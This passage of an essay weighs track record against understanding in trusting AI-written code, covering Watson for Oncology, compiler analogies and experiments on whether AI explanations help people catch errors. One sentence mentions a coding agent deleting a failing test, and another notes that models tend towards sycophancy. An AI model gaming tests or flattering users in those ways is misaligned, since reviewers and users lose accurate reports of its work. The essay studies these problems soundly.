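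When she does check the output, the check becomes part of the process that produces her belief, and the reliability of the whole process is what counts. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* makes a related proposal, to count complementarity, where a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, as a further reliability indicator. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 functions right, and her tests pass all of those and catch 15 of the 20 wrong ones. She accepts 85 functions, of which 94 percent are right. The five wrong ones all have faults that her tests can't detect, so running the same tests again would not help.

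### When conditions change

A record comes from particular conditions, and an opaque model gives little indication of which of them mattered. This leads to an objection:

1. A good record supports trust in a new case only if whatever made the system succeed is still present.
2. Someone who does not know why the system succeeded cannot tell whether it is.
3. So a record alone does not support trust under new conditions.

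IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had a good reputation in the United States, though Durán notes reports that many of the claims for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to local doctors' judgment. Afroogh and colleagues mention systems for predicting sepsis that turned out to detect patterns in hospital workflow, not the biology of the disease, so a hospital with different routines would have had little reason to expect the same results.

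Durán replies that an algorithm may be only "locally" reliable, so people should test it again wherever they want to use it. The Watson case gives this reply some support, because doctors found the mismatch by comparing Watson's recommendations with their own, without examining how the system worked. However, a recommendation that differs from those of local doctors is not necessarily wrong.

The case for relying on tests is stronger when failures can be found before they do harm. For example, an engineer can run last month's refunds through a new refund function and compare the totals before any customer receives a refund. Retesting is much less useful if the first failure is a disaster, if testers never trigger the defect, or if nobody notices that conditions have changed. Users of a hosted language model may not notice when the model changes, so they may be relying on the track record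 of an earlier version. An engineer at Mechanical Orchard, a company that modernises mainframe software, complains that the model "keeps changing under our feet" and comes with no list of changes, though so far the changes have mostly been for the better.

The reply also assumes that people can tell which cases are of the same kind. The bill-splitting function is short, handles money, and may receive negative numbers, and the model may have a different record on each of these kinds of function. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. To choose the right category, the engineer needs some idea of what makes the model fail. She could get it by studying many of the model's outputs, so the objection does not show that she needs to know how the model works.

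### Unexplained medicines and opaque colleagues

People have taken acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades, although researchers still cannot fully explain how it works. Afroogh and colleagues use this example to argue for verification. If clinical trials can justify taking a drug that is not fully understood, and tests can provide comparable evidence about an AI system, then not understanding how the system works is no reason in itself to refuse its output.

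Medical history also supports the claim about trials, because plausible mechanisms have misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking out more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked just as well.

The analogy between drug trials and tests of AI systems is limited. Every tablet contains the same compound, so a trial tests what patients will take, whereas a language model writes a new function for each request. Testing that function is more like a drug trial, while benchmarking the model is more like examining the pharmacist. The analogy therefore supports trusting code that an engineer has tested, but not code she merges unread because the model scored well on a benchmark.

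Doctors also accept unexplained treatments because, given the limits of biological knowledge, they often have no alternative. Bridge engineers have a good theory of loads and materials, so people expect them to explain why a bridge will stand. Software is more like bridges than drugs in this respect. The rules of Java determine what the eight lines do with a sum of minus 100, so somebody can work out exactly why the refunds come out wrong. The software engineer's colleagues can reasonably expect her to explain how the function behaves.

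Those colleagues are opaque as well. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of people who say they chose a seat for its comfort or its light, when the real cause was which hand they favour. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates their case in order to attack it:

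1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. So the concern is mistaken.

Hill does not dispute that AI systems can be as transparent as people, but objects to concluding that the two deserve the same treatment. Human thought processes evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so people have long experience of how they go wrong. AI systems change quickly, and their makers train them on different data for different goals. Hill argues that if new kinds of people appeared as fast and differed as much, we should not entrust our decisions to them either, so it isn't a double standard to ask more of AI.

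This is a good reason to treat a colleague's record as more informative than a model's. A colleague who has handled refunds correctly for years will probably do so next week, but the model may have been updated by then. Still, unpredictability is only a reason to want more assurance of some kind. Hill takes this to mean more transparency and does not consider whether more thorough checking would be enough. Zerilli and colleagues also regard transparency as desirable and question only how much of it critics demand.

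Teams also trust colleagues without understanding how their minds work. Mechanical Orchard hires people whose code it expects to trust, has them work in pairs or review each other's changes, and tests the result. An engineer at the company points out that careless use of a language model removes all three safeguards, since nobody has interviewed the model, and people may read neither its code nor its tests.

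A reviewer can reject a bad change without understanding why the model made it, as a case in Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* shows. The software security company makes Vendetect, a tool that finds code copied from one project to another. A user whose copy had crashed asked Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself repeatedly, which can exhaust a program's memory, and submitted a pull request that rewrote it. The crash stopped, but the tool no longer produced any output and its tests failed. The reviewer, who had written the original function, knew that it never called itself more than a few times. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which the user's Mac treated as the same. Testing exposed the bad change, and the reviewer found the cause by knowing the program and debugging it.

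### Interpretable models or expert verification

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box ones. Those explanations come from a second method that approximates the model after the fact. If the approximation were perfect, people could use it in place of the model. Since it isn't, some explanations are wrong, and users can't tell which. Afroogh and colleagues retell one of Rudin's examples, in which a method that highlights the important parts of an image gave almost the same explanation for why a picture of a dog might be labelled "husky" as for why it might be labelled "flute".

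A reliabilist can accept all of this and still doubt that choosing interpretable models is the remedy. People can follow an interpretable model's reasoning and find that it is wrong, but if an opaque model makes fewer mistakes, choosing the interpretable one leaves more mistakes to catch. Suppose the opaque model misdiagnoses 50 patients in 1,000 and the interpretable one 80. Those who prefer the interpretable model have to show that its transparency will help doctors catch at least 30 more errors than they would catch with the opaque one. Where an interpretable model performs just as well, this objection doesn't apply, and Rudin's position is hard to fault.

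No interpretable model can write software as language models do, so Rudin's advice does not directly apply to code generation. It does bear on what an engineer should ask a language model to do. She could have it split each bill as it comes in, but then an opaque model would be making decisions about customers' money. If she instead has it write a function once to split the bills, the program that makes the decisions is eight lines that anyone on her team can read. An opaque model can therefore help produce the kind of system Rudin recommends.

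Reliability also doesn't satisfy people who want transparency for reasons other than accuracy. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that even a reliable and fair algorithm can undermine people's autonomy if it hides how they could affect the outcome. A man who is refused a loan may want to know what he could change, and he can't learn that from the fact that the system is usually right. The engineers in the 2022 workshops had a milder version of this complaint when they asked how to steer a model towards better code.

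Afroogh and colleagues share Rudin's distrust of after-the-fact explanations but recommend a different replacement. They argue in a position paper that qualified experts should test AI systems against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify those that perform consistently. Users would then rely on the experts, much as patients rely on doctors without studying pharmacology.

Part of their case is the logical argument that the second model either matches the first completely, in which case the first is already interpretable and needs no explaining, or leaves a gap that needs a third model to explain it, and so on without end. This proves less than they claim. An incomplete explanation, like an incomplete map, can still be useful to someone who knows roughly how accurate it is, and it does not need another to explain what it omits. A complete and faithful explanation of an opaque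 model would be a success, even if it made further explanation unnecessary. The examples of misleading explanations are better evidence for their position.

The proposal also fits some kinds of AI better than others. Experts can certify a system that reads X-rays because it performs the same task each time, but somebody would still have to check each function that a certified code generator wrote. For coding agents and other systems that choose their own actions, Afroogh and colleagues call for tamper-resistant records of what the agent did and for rules that the software enforces while it runs. A reviewer could learn from such a record, for example, that an agent had deleted a failing test. The reviewer would then know about the process at the level of files and commands, without needing any insight into the model's weights.

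They still want researchers to study models, and one of the four parts of their programme is "model-centered interpretability", the technical analysis of what a model computes. They value it for debugging and science, and object only when people present its findings as explanations of the world or as reasons for users to trust a system. People can rely on what testing has established while research into mechanisms continues, as they do with acetaminophen.

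### The compiler analogy

One argument for running a language model's code without reading it is that engineers already, and rightly, do this with compiled code. A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into instructions for the processor, and hardly anyone inspects the result. At the AI Engineer Code Summit in New York, several attendees told an engineer from Trail of Bits that language models are the next step of the same sort. On this view, a language model is also a translator, from English into code, and those who insist on reading its output are making the same mistake as the programmers who once resisted C because it gave them less control.

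Trail of Bits replies that compilers are deterministic and preserve a program's meaning, and that language models guarantee neither. Mechanical Orchard's engineer doubts that determinism is why people trust compilers. Web browsers compile JavaScript while it runs and may produce different instructions each time, yet programmers trust them. The engineer's explanation is that compilers have worked many times and have not caused problems for a long time.

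Determinism seems the weaker part of the objection, since a repeatable output can still be wrong. Preserving meaning matters more. The definition of C specifies what most programs should do, so a compiler that changes what such a program does has a bug. But a request to "add error handling" has no single defined meaning to preserve, since it could mean catching exceptions, validating inputs, returning error codes or keeping a log.

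A model can lose meaning even when the request includes exact code. Trail of Bits gave three leading models of late 2025 a C function that adds one to a whole number and asked for a Python translation. All three produced the same obvious translation. But an ordinary whole number in C has a maximum, typically 2,147,483,647, and the language does not define what happens when a program adds one to it. Python returns the next number. None of the answers mentioned this difference, and no model could have resolved it from the code alone, because the right translation depends on what the original programmer expected. The example is also a warning about robustness analysis, because the three answers agreed and all had the same omission.

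Compilers preserve only what the language defines. Cryptographic code, for example, has to take the same time whatever the input, because attackers can work out secrets from small differences in timing. Most languages have no way to state this requirement, so programmers had to write such code in low-level assembly language until Trail of Bits recently extended LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. Even with a compiler, programmers can safely leave the output unread only for properties that somebody has specified.

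Mechanical Orchard's engineer is right that a track record matters, since nobody would trust a compiler with frequent bugs, even if its language were perfectly defined. But the definition makes the record more informative, because millions of programs test the compiler against the same rules, and what counts as a failure doesn't depend on who finds it. A language model's successes are harder to add up because the same request can mean different things to different people.

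Sometimes the track record belongs to the generated program rather than the model. The programmer Steve Yegge says he has never looked at the code of his tool Beads, which has 225,000 lines and tens of thousands of daily users. Because of those users, an engineer at Mechanical Orchard would trust Beads about as much as most open-source software, but would trust code that a model had written for one person much less. The library whenwords contains only specifications and tests, and leaves the code for a model to write. This is closer to using a compiler, because the input specifies what a correct output must do.

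The engineer still reads every line that a model writes, but describes a condition for stopping that a colleague, Kate Spinney, suggested. Spinney would be happy not to look at a model's code once she had spent five hours reviewing its earlier code without wanting to remove or greatly change any of it. This is a reliabilist standard, and it shares reliabilism's difficulty with new conditions. If she spent those five hours reading code for web pages, she would learn little about how the model handles payments.

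Language models differ from compilers in ways that give engineers good reason to read generated code before running it, but these differences don't justify requiring engineers to understand the model, since most don't understand their compilers either. Few could explain how a compiler decides which values to keep in the processor's fastest memory, and knowing would rarely help them judge a program. They do have a precise definition of correct compiler output and long experience of compilers producing it. Trail of Bits wants similar assurance for language models, from tools that can prove a generated change preserves the code's intended behaviour. Until engineers have such tools, it advises them to review generated code thoroughly and never to merge it without testing.

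## What explanations do to people's ability to catch errors

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. When the engineer requests a bill-splitting function, the model will probably include a paragraph about how its eight lines of code work. That paragraph could help her find the refund defect or persuade her that there isn't one. If the model writes only that the function hands out leftover cents one at a time so that the shares add up exactly, it repeats its mistake in fluent English. If it adds a worked example in which a 100-cent refund is split into three of 33 cents, she can add them up and see that a cent is missing.

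### Explanations that make checking easier

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves someone's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. In one of their examples, an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. A user who sees only this answer has to solve the maze herself or trust the AI. If the AI also draws its path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. They compare this to NP-complete problems, a class of mathematical problems whose solutions can take exponentially long to find but are quick to check.

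The same kind of explanation can help people check the answer to one question but not another. Suppose an AI highlights the text that most influenced its answer. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough to check the answer. If the question is whether a film review is positive, the AI may highlight praise for the special effects and answer yes, although the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. To discover the mistake, the user has to read the whole review, which she hoped to avoid.

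Even a maze path allows only partial verification. If the path crosses a wall, that route is invalid, but another route may exist. A valid path to one exit also doesn't show which of three exits is closest. To check that, Fok and Weld expect that users would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, they judged that the explanations allowed verification, and in all five a person working with the AI did better than either alone. In the other 24, explanations never clearly produced that benefit. The match is perfect, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. The evidence would be stronger if they had predicted the results.

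An explanation can help people catch an error only if they examine it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking much easier. If an AI answers a question about a short text and its explanation takes as long to read as the text, many people will skip both and accept the answer.

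Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right about 80 percent of the time. For some participants it also highlighted its path, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path did not reliably change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are hard to solve unaided, people accepted wrong exits less often when they saw the path.

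The explanation's format affected how often people caught errors. When the researchers replaced the highlighted path with a list of directions ("left, up, right"), participants accepted wrong exits about as often as they did with no explanation. The directions contained the same information, but people had to trace them through the maze step by step. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version.

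Participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one. If one suggestion in five is wrong and checking always leads to the right exit, checking adds an average of ten cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one.

In the last study, participants chose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller payment for a maze with an explanation too. The software adjusted the smaller payment after each choice to find the amount at which a participant had no preference. Participants valued explanations more when they saved more work. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

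Errors are easy to catch in these mazes because anyone can recognise a wall and the researchers made sure every wrong path crossed one. A language model's argument for a wrong answer may contain no mistake that obvious.

### Sources compared with written explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared written explanations with two other ways of helping people check an answer. Their 162 participants each judged 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had made these plausible. According to the article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, feeding the bird's predators cut nest predation from 53 to 22 percent. The false answer was that feeding them raised breeding success by 35 percent.

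One group could read the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs from it that a standard search method had picked as the closest word match to the answer. The last group saw a language model's explanation and could not read the article. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the accuracy and acceptance figures.

| Measure | Full article | Retrieved paragraphs | Model-written explanation |
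| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

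The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, and all three groups were about equally confident in their judgments. Accuracy, however, combines two abilities, accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. If r is the share of right answers that people accept and d is the share of wrong answers that they reject, then:

accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3d

acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − d)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes r and leaves accuracy − acceptance = 0.6d − 0.3. So d = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6. For people who read explanations, d is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.40. The results are approximate because the share of wrong answers was 30 percent only on average.

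Irons and colleagues also analysed the wrong answers separately, and the groups ranked in the same order as in this calculation. People with explanations caught reliably fewer errors than people with the full article, by 1.18 standard deviations, and than people with the retrieved paragraphs, by 1.78.

If 30 out of 100 answers were wrong, people given explanations would accept about 18 of the wrong answers. People given the full article would accept about eight, and people given retrieved paragraphs about six. But people given explanations would reject only about one right answer, compared with six for those given the full article and 11 for those given retrieved paragraphs. These differences largely cancel out in overall accuracy.

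If the calculated rates stayed the same, people with explanations would make more correct judgments than people with the full article once the AI was right more than about 82 percent of the time. But the people with explanations would still miss more than half of the AI's errors. For the engineer, who might send customers the wrong refunds, a missed error may do far more harm than a needless second look, so overall accuracy would be a poor guide to which kind of help to use.

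Fok and Weld argue that accepting a wrong answer is not always overreliance. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time would be sensible to defer to an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time, even though it will occasionally be wrong. That argument is weak here because accepting every answer would have produced 70 percent correct judgments, while people who had the article reached almost 86 percent.

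The explanations also raised trust in the AI that supplied the answers. Participants trusted the explanations themselves no more than other participants trusted the articles or retrieved paragraphs. All three groups judged answers from the same set, so the explanation group's higher trust in the AI can't reflect better answers and was unwarranted by the standard of Jacovi and colleagues. People who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers.

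The experiment's instructions probably made the explanations more misleading. They said that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had prompted the model to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers left those objections in. Participants therefore expected an impartial check but mostly read arguments that the answer was correct. An AI asked to look for errors might have helped them more, so the 40 percent figure doesn't apply to AI checking in general.

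People judged complicated answers, such as lists and summaries, less accurately with an explanation than with the full article. The kind of support made no reliable difference to accuracy for short facts, such as where a study took place. This analysis was exploratory, but it matters for code because a pull request often changes several things at once.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment to compare the effects of explanations and links to sources, and included answers with neither. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented system called Theta answered half of the questions correctly.

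| What accompanied the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with the model's wrong answers more often than with its right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. People rejected wrong answers 31.8 percent of the time when they came with sources alone, but 23.1 percent of the time when they also came with an explanation.

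Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without support, 65.3 percent of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6 percent when the wrong answer came with an explanation. People who feel that an explanation has answered their question have less reason to look for the error.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for people who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were also real and relevant, which is not always true of sources that language models supply.

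In an earlier part of the same work, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. When its first answer was wrong, participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of 13 cases. They later repeated the tasks and could ask ChatGPT to explain step by step, provide sources or say why it might be wrong. They changed only three of 47 answers. One participant checked sources and discovered that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong size for a Go board. The study was too small to measure how well such prompts work.

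The CSIRO participants caught far more errors with retrieved paragraphs than Theta's users did with links. The tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, but part of the reason is probably that three paragraphs from the right article are quicker to check than three web pages. Irons and colleagues also excluded people who appeared not to use the material.

### When explanations help people find errors

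Some of Theta's explanations did make people more sceptical. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The wrong answer to the question about Brazil was yes, but the explanation gave Brazil's population as around 213 million and South America's as around 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent when it was consistent.

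Readers could spot these contradictions without outside knowledge, just as they could spot the path through a wall. But Kim and colleagues did not add the contradictions deliberately. The contradictions arose on three particular questions, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference. Users also cannot count on a wrong explanation to contradict itself, since nine of the 12 did not.

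*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations helped people recover from an AI's errors. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI. When they saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with 62.5 percent of its right answers and recovered from 27.5 percent of its errors. When they also saw a language model's explanation, they agreed with 89.2 percent of its right answers and recovered from 47.5 percent of its errors. Explanations by human experts helped less, with 68.3 percent agreement and 36.2 percent recovery.

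Overall, participants with model-written explanations got 72.5 percent of the questions right. The reported rates imply that the AI was right on 60 percent, so these participants did better than the AI alone. Participants who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5 percent right and would have done better by accepting every answer.

This 2026 result complicates Fok and Weld's table, which lists an earlier experiment with LSAT logical reasoning questions among those whose explanations did not allow verification. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations in that experiment were too hard to follow. The new result suggests that people can use a written argument to check an answer to such a question if the argument is good enough. Logic questions are a favourable case, because everything the reader needs to check the argument is on the page. An explanation of a factual answer usually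 rests on further facts, which the reader would have to look up. Even on the logic questions, people with the best explanations failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors.

The newest evidence on fact-checking is also less discouraging than the CSIRO results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a study in which people judged a model's verdicts using evidence and several kinds of explanation. Participants did not overrely on the model any more with explanations than without them, and they often used the evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations. Those who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations more, while those who said they relied on it less used the evidence more.

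Several experiments, including Kim and colleagues', have found that explanations make people agree with an AI whether or not it is right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) therefore proposes a measure of how well a justification helps users tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It finds that helping users do this better requires information from outside the answer, suited to the subject. For the bill-splitting function, this could be the company's refund rule or the result of running the code on a negative sum. A longer explanation of the loop would not give the engineer an independent fact to check it against.

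### Trust and agreement in code review

In the code-review experiment by Gao and colleagues, participants trusted the AI most when it gave full explanations, but agreed with it most when it gave only review comments. They agreed with about 89 percent of its recommendations with comments alone, 77.45 percent with full explanations, and 66.67 percent with neither. The researchers suggest that detailed explanations may have led people to question the AI more closely.

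The experiment could not show whether explanations helped people catch bad recommendations, because it included no bad ones. Participants reviewed nine old pull requests from a public collection of Python programs, and every AI recommendation matched the project's real decision to accept or reject the change. By that standard, people with full explanations overruled correct advice in 23 of 102 decisions, people with only comments did so in 11, and people with neither did so in 34. People with only comments agreed with the AI more often and were therefore more accurate, but anyone who accepted every recommendation would have had a perfect score.

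One participant accepted a change that the AI had recommended rejecting, because the AI's argument seemed plausible but its verdict seemed to contradict that argument. Reviewers should apply this kind of scrutiny. In this experiment it led the participant to disagree with the project, but it might have prevented a mistake if the recommendation had been flawed.

The drop in agreement from comments alone to full explanations could also be due to chance. Only two differences were statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Compared with when they saw a bare recommendation, people trusted the AI more when they saw full explanations and agreed with it more often when they saw comments. A fault in the software that shuffled the tasks paired some groups of pull requests with some levels of explanation too often, so differences between the pull requests may have affected the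 results.

Participants seldom gave the AI as a reason for their decisions and mostly wrote about whether the code was readable, maintainable and correct. They mentioned the AI's recommendation 20 times, always in cases where it had given comments or explanations. Gao and colleagues recommend a larger experiment combining different levels of explanation with both correct and flawed recommendations. This could measure error detection directly, as Irons and colleagues did with facts from articles.

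### Justifying an answer and describing the model

Almost all the explanations in these experiments justify an answer rather than describe how a model computed it. In the maze studies, the researchers only simulated the AI and drew its paths themselves. Kim and colleagues gave ChatGPT an answer, right or wrong, and asked why it was correct. Irons and colleagues had a model produce wrong answers on purpose, then asked it to justify them. The model gave each wrong answer because the researchers had asked for one, and none of the explanations participants saw included that reason.

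The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether understanding a model's mechanics would help people catch its errors, because they didn't teach participants how the model works. They test the common practice of attaching a plausible argument to an answer, which can make people accept more errors, especially when they have no easy way to check the argument.

Users can easily mistake a model's justification of an answer for an account of how it reached that answer. In a study by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 16 participants regarded ChatGPT's explanations as at least somewhat accurate accounts of how it had reached its answers. Sources or step-by-step reasoning strengthened this impression. Some participants who knew more about language models disagreed, and one said that ChatGPT had been trained to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find it useful.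 Whether a model's explanation faithfully describes its process is a separate question, which researchers can investigate by studying the model itself.

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. A mathematician may guess a result by intuition and write a proof afterwards. The proof does not describe how she found the result, but other people can still check it. The complete weights of a large linear model would faithfully describe its calculation, but they would hardly help a user decide whether an answer was right. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may teach people over time what a system can do, and that explanations in general may help developers find faults in a model.

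Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visible Reasoning* that people need more than the output, because users who see only an answer must either accept it without sufficient grounds or reject it without knowing how to correct it. The problem is worst when an AI combines information from many places and users can't easily check the result. For example, a student who asks for career advice cannot compare the recommendation with a known correct answer.

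Researchers at Amazon Web Services built a panel that shows which sources most influenced an AI agent's recommendation. Separate software scores each source without asking the model to explain itself. The score depends on how similar the source's text is to the final answer and the agent's intermediate reasoning, and on how directly the source fed into the answer. In their example, the agent recommends that a fictional mathematics student become a policy analyst, and the panel ranks the student's social media profile as the strongest influence, with a score of 0.74. When the user excludes that profile and runs the agent again, it recommends data science instead.

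This comes closer to describing the process than the explanations in the other experiments, and it gives the user something to act on. If Alex thinks his social media posts are a poor basis for choosing a career, he has learned something he couldn't have learned from the recommendation alone, but he still doesn't know which career would suit him better.

The scores measure only similarity between texts, so a source can score high without having caused the answer. To test the rankings, Anbalagan and colleagues removed the highest-ranked source and then the lowest-ranked one in each of three scenarios. Removing the highest-ranked source changed the answer more every time. This is encouraging, but the test covered only three cases with invented data. In the scenario about investing in the chipmaker Nvidia, the four sources scored 0.70, 0.68, 0.67 and 0.66. The researchers take this as a sign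 that company finances and the wider economy mattered more than news, but such small differences only weakly support that conclusion.

Their evidence about users is even weaker. After guided sessions, 46 of 50 participants said the panel had helped them understand and trust the recommendation. Everyone saw the panel, so there was no comparison group, and nobody tested whether it helped people detect bad advice. The CSIRO participants also gave model-written explanations an average of 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness, but they missed more than half of the errors.

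## What knowledge of the model's workings adds

Almost none of the explanations in those experiments told people how a model works. An engineer who wanted to know more about the model that wrote her bill-splitting function could learn about language models in general, look at the probability the model gave each token, or ask the model to explain its answer. She could also worry about tendencies that the model's track record does not show. This knowledge is useful for her decision only if it lets her do something that she can't do by reading and testing the eight lines.

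### Knowing how language models work in general

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know more about AI are less keen to use it, the opposite of what most people expect. In one of their seven studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and rated, on a five-point scale, how much of their written assignments they would hand to a chatbot. Each additional correct answer was associated with a rating about 0.05 points lower, a difference of roughly one point between the worst score and the best.

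In another of the studies, better-informed people rated AI slightly more capable than other people did. Tully and colleagues think people who know little about AI are keener on it because they are more likely to find it magical that software can write a love poem. For tasks that do not seem to call for human qualities, better-informed people were keener.

The link is less certain for tools that write text. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the study that had asked 401 people which AI tools they used. For image generators, health apps and similar products, people who knew less were clearly more likely to have tried them. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was weak and could be due to chance after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. It reappeared with the original study's adjustments.

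Wanting to use a tool is different from accepting its wrong answers. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested whether teaching pupils about ChatGPT made them less likely to accept its wrong answers. They gave 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of them. Nineteen of the pupils had first spent about four minutes reading a text on next-token prediction, the system's limits and how to use it wisely. These pupils accepted 49 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 56 percent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37 percent of the right answers, compared with 19 percent for the others, and that difference was statistically reliable. Overall, the pupils who had read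 the text made the right choice about the advice 57 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for the others.

Even when the pupils rejected a wrong answer, they found the correct one only 22 times out of 69, because finding it required them to solve the puzzle.

The text seems to have made pupils warier of everything ChatGPT told them. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* reports something similar from two image-classification experiments in which the researchers made an AI's advice worse as the session went on. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

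A short lesson on how language models work can still make people more alert to contradictions. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) reused the invented system Theta with 604 people, some of whom first watched a video of less than five minutes on how language models generate text. People agreed with Theta about 75 percent of the time whether they had seen this video or no video. But when Theta's explanation contradicted itself, those who had seen the video agreed 57 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent across all participants. This modest gain in vigilance may not have made people more accurate, because the researchers had put contradictions into right answers as often as into wrong ones.

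The most encouraging result comes from a workshop that included practice. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) compared 76 French pupils aged 13 to 15 who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. The workshop taught how language models generate text and why they fail, and had pupils practise judging answers and revising prompts. Two days later, everyone solved six science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts, half of which left out important information. When using these incomplete prompts, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. Workshop pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and did modestly better on the problems. However, Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes rather than individuals, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop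 missed the test. The study also cannot separate the effects of teaching mechanics and checking, because the workshop taught both. Given the Estonian result, practice seems the more probable cause.

Some knowledge of how models fail helps people get better output in the first place. Language models tend towards sycophancy, or agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) describes an experiment in which 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, then revised their rankings with an AI's help. After training in how to prompt, they received advice that copied their own mistakes less often, though the training did not stop errors from spreading. The engineer could likewise ask a model to look for faults in her function without first saying that she thinks it is correct.

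How well informed people feel is a poor guide to whether they have benefited. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that people who role-played the training of a language model rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 points, compared with 51.4 in a control group. But among the French pupils, answers to questionnaires about AI did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which AI-literate users of ChatGPT overestimated their performance more than novices did.

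General knowledge of how the model works mostly helps the engineer decide where to look for mistakes. A list of the model's past mistakes could do the same without any such knowledge. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends giving users both plain summaries of how well a system performs and lessons on how it operates.

### Why an improbable token may be correct

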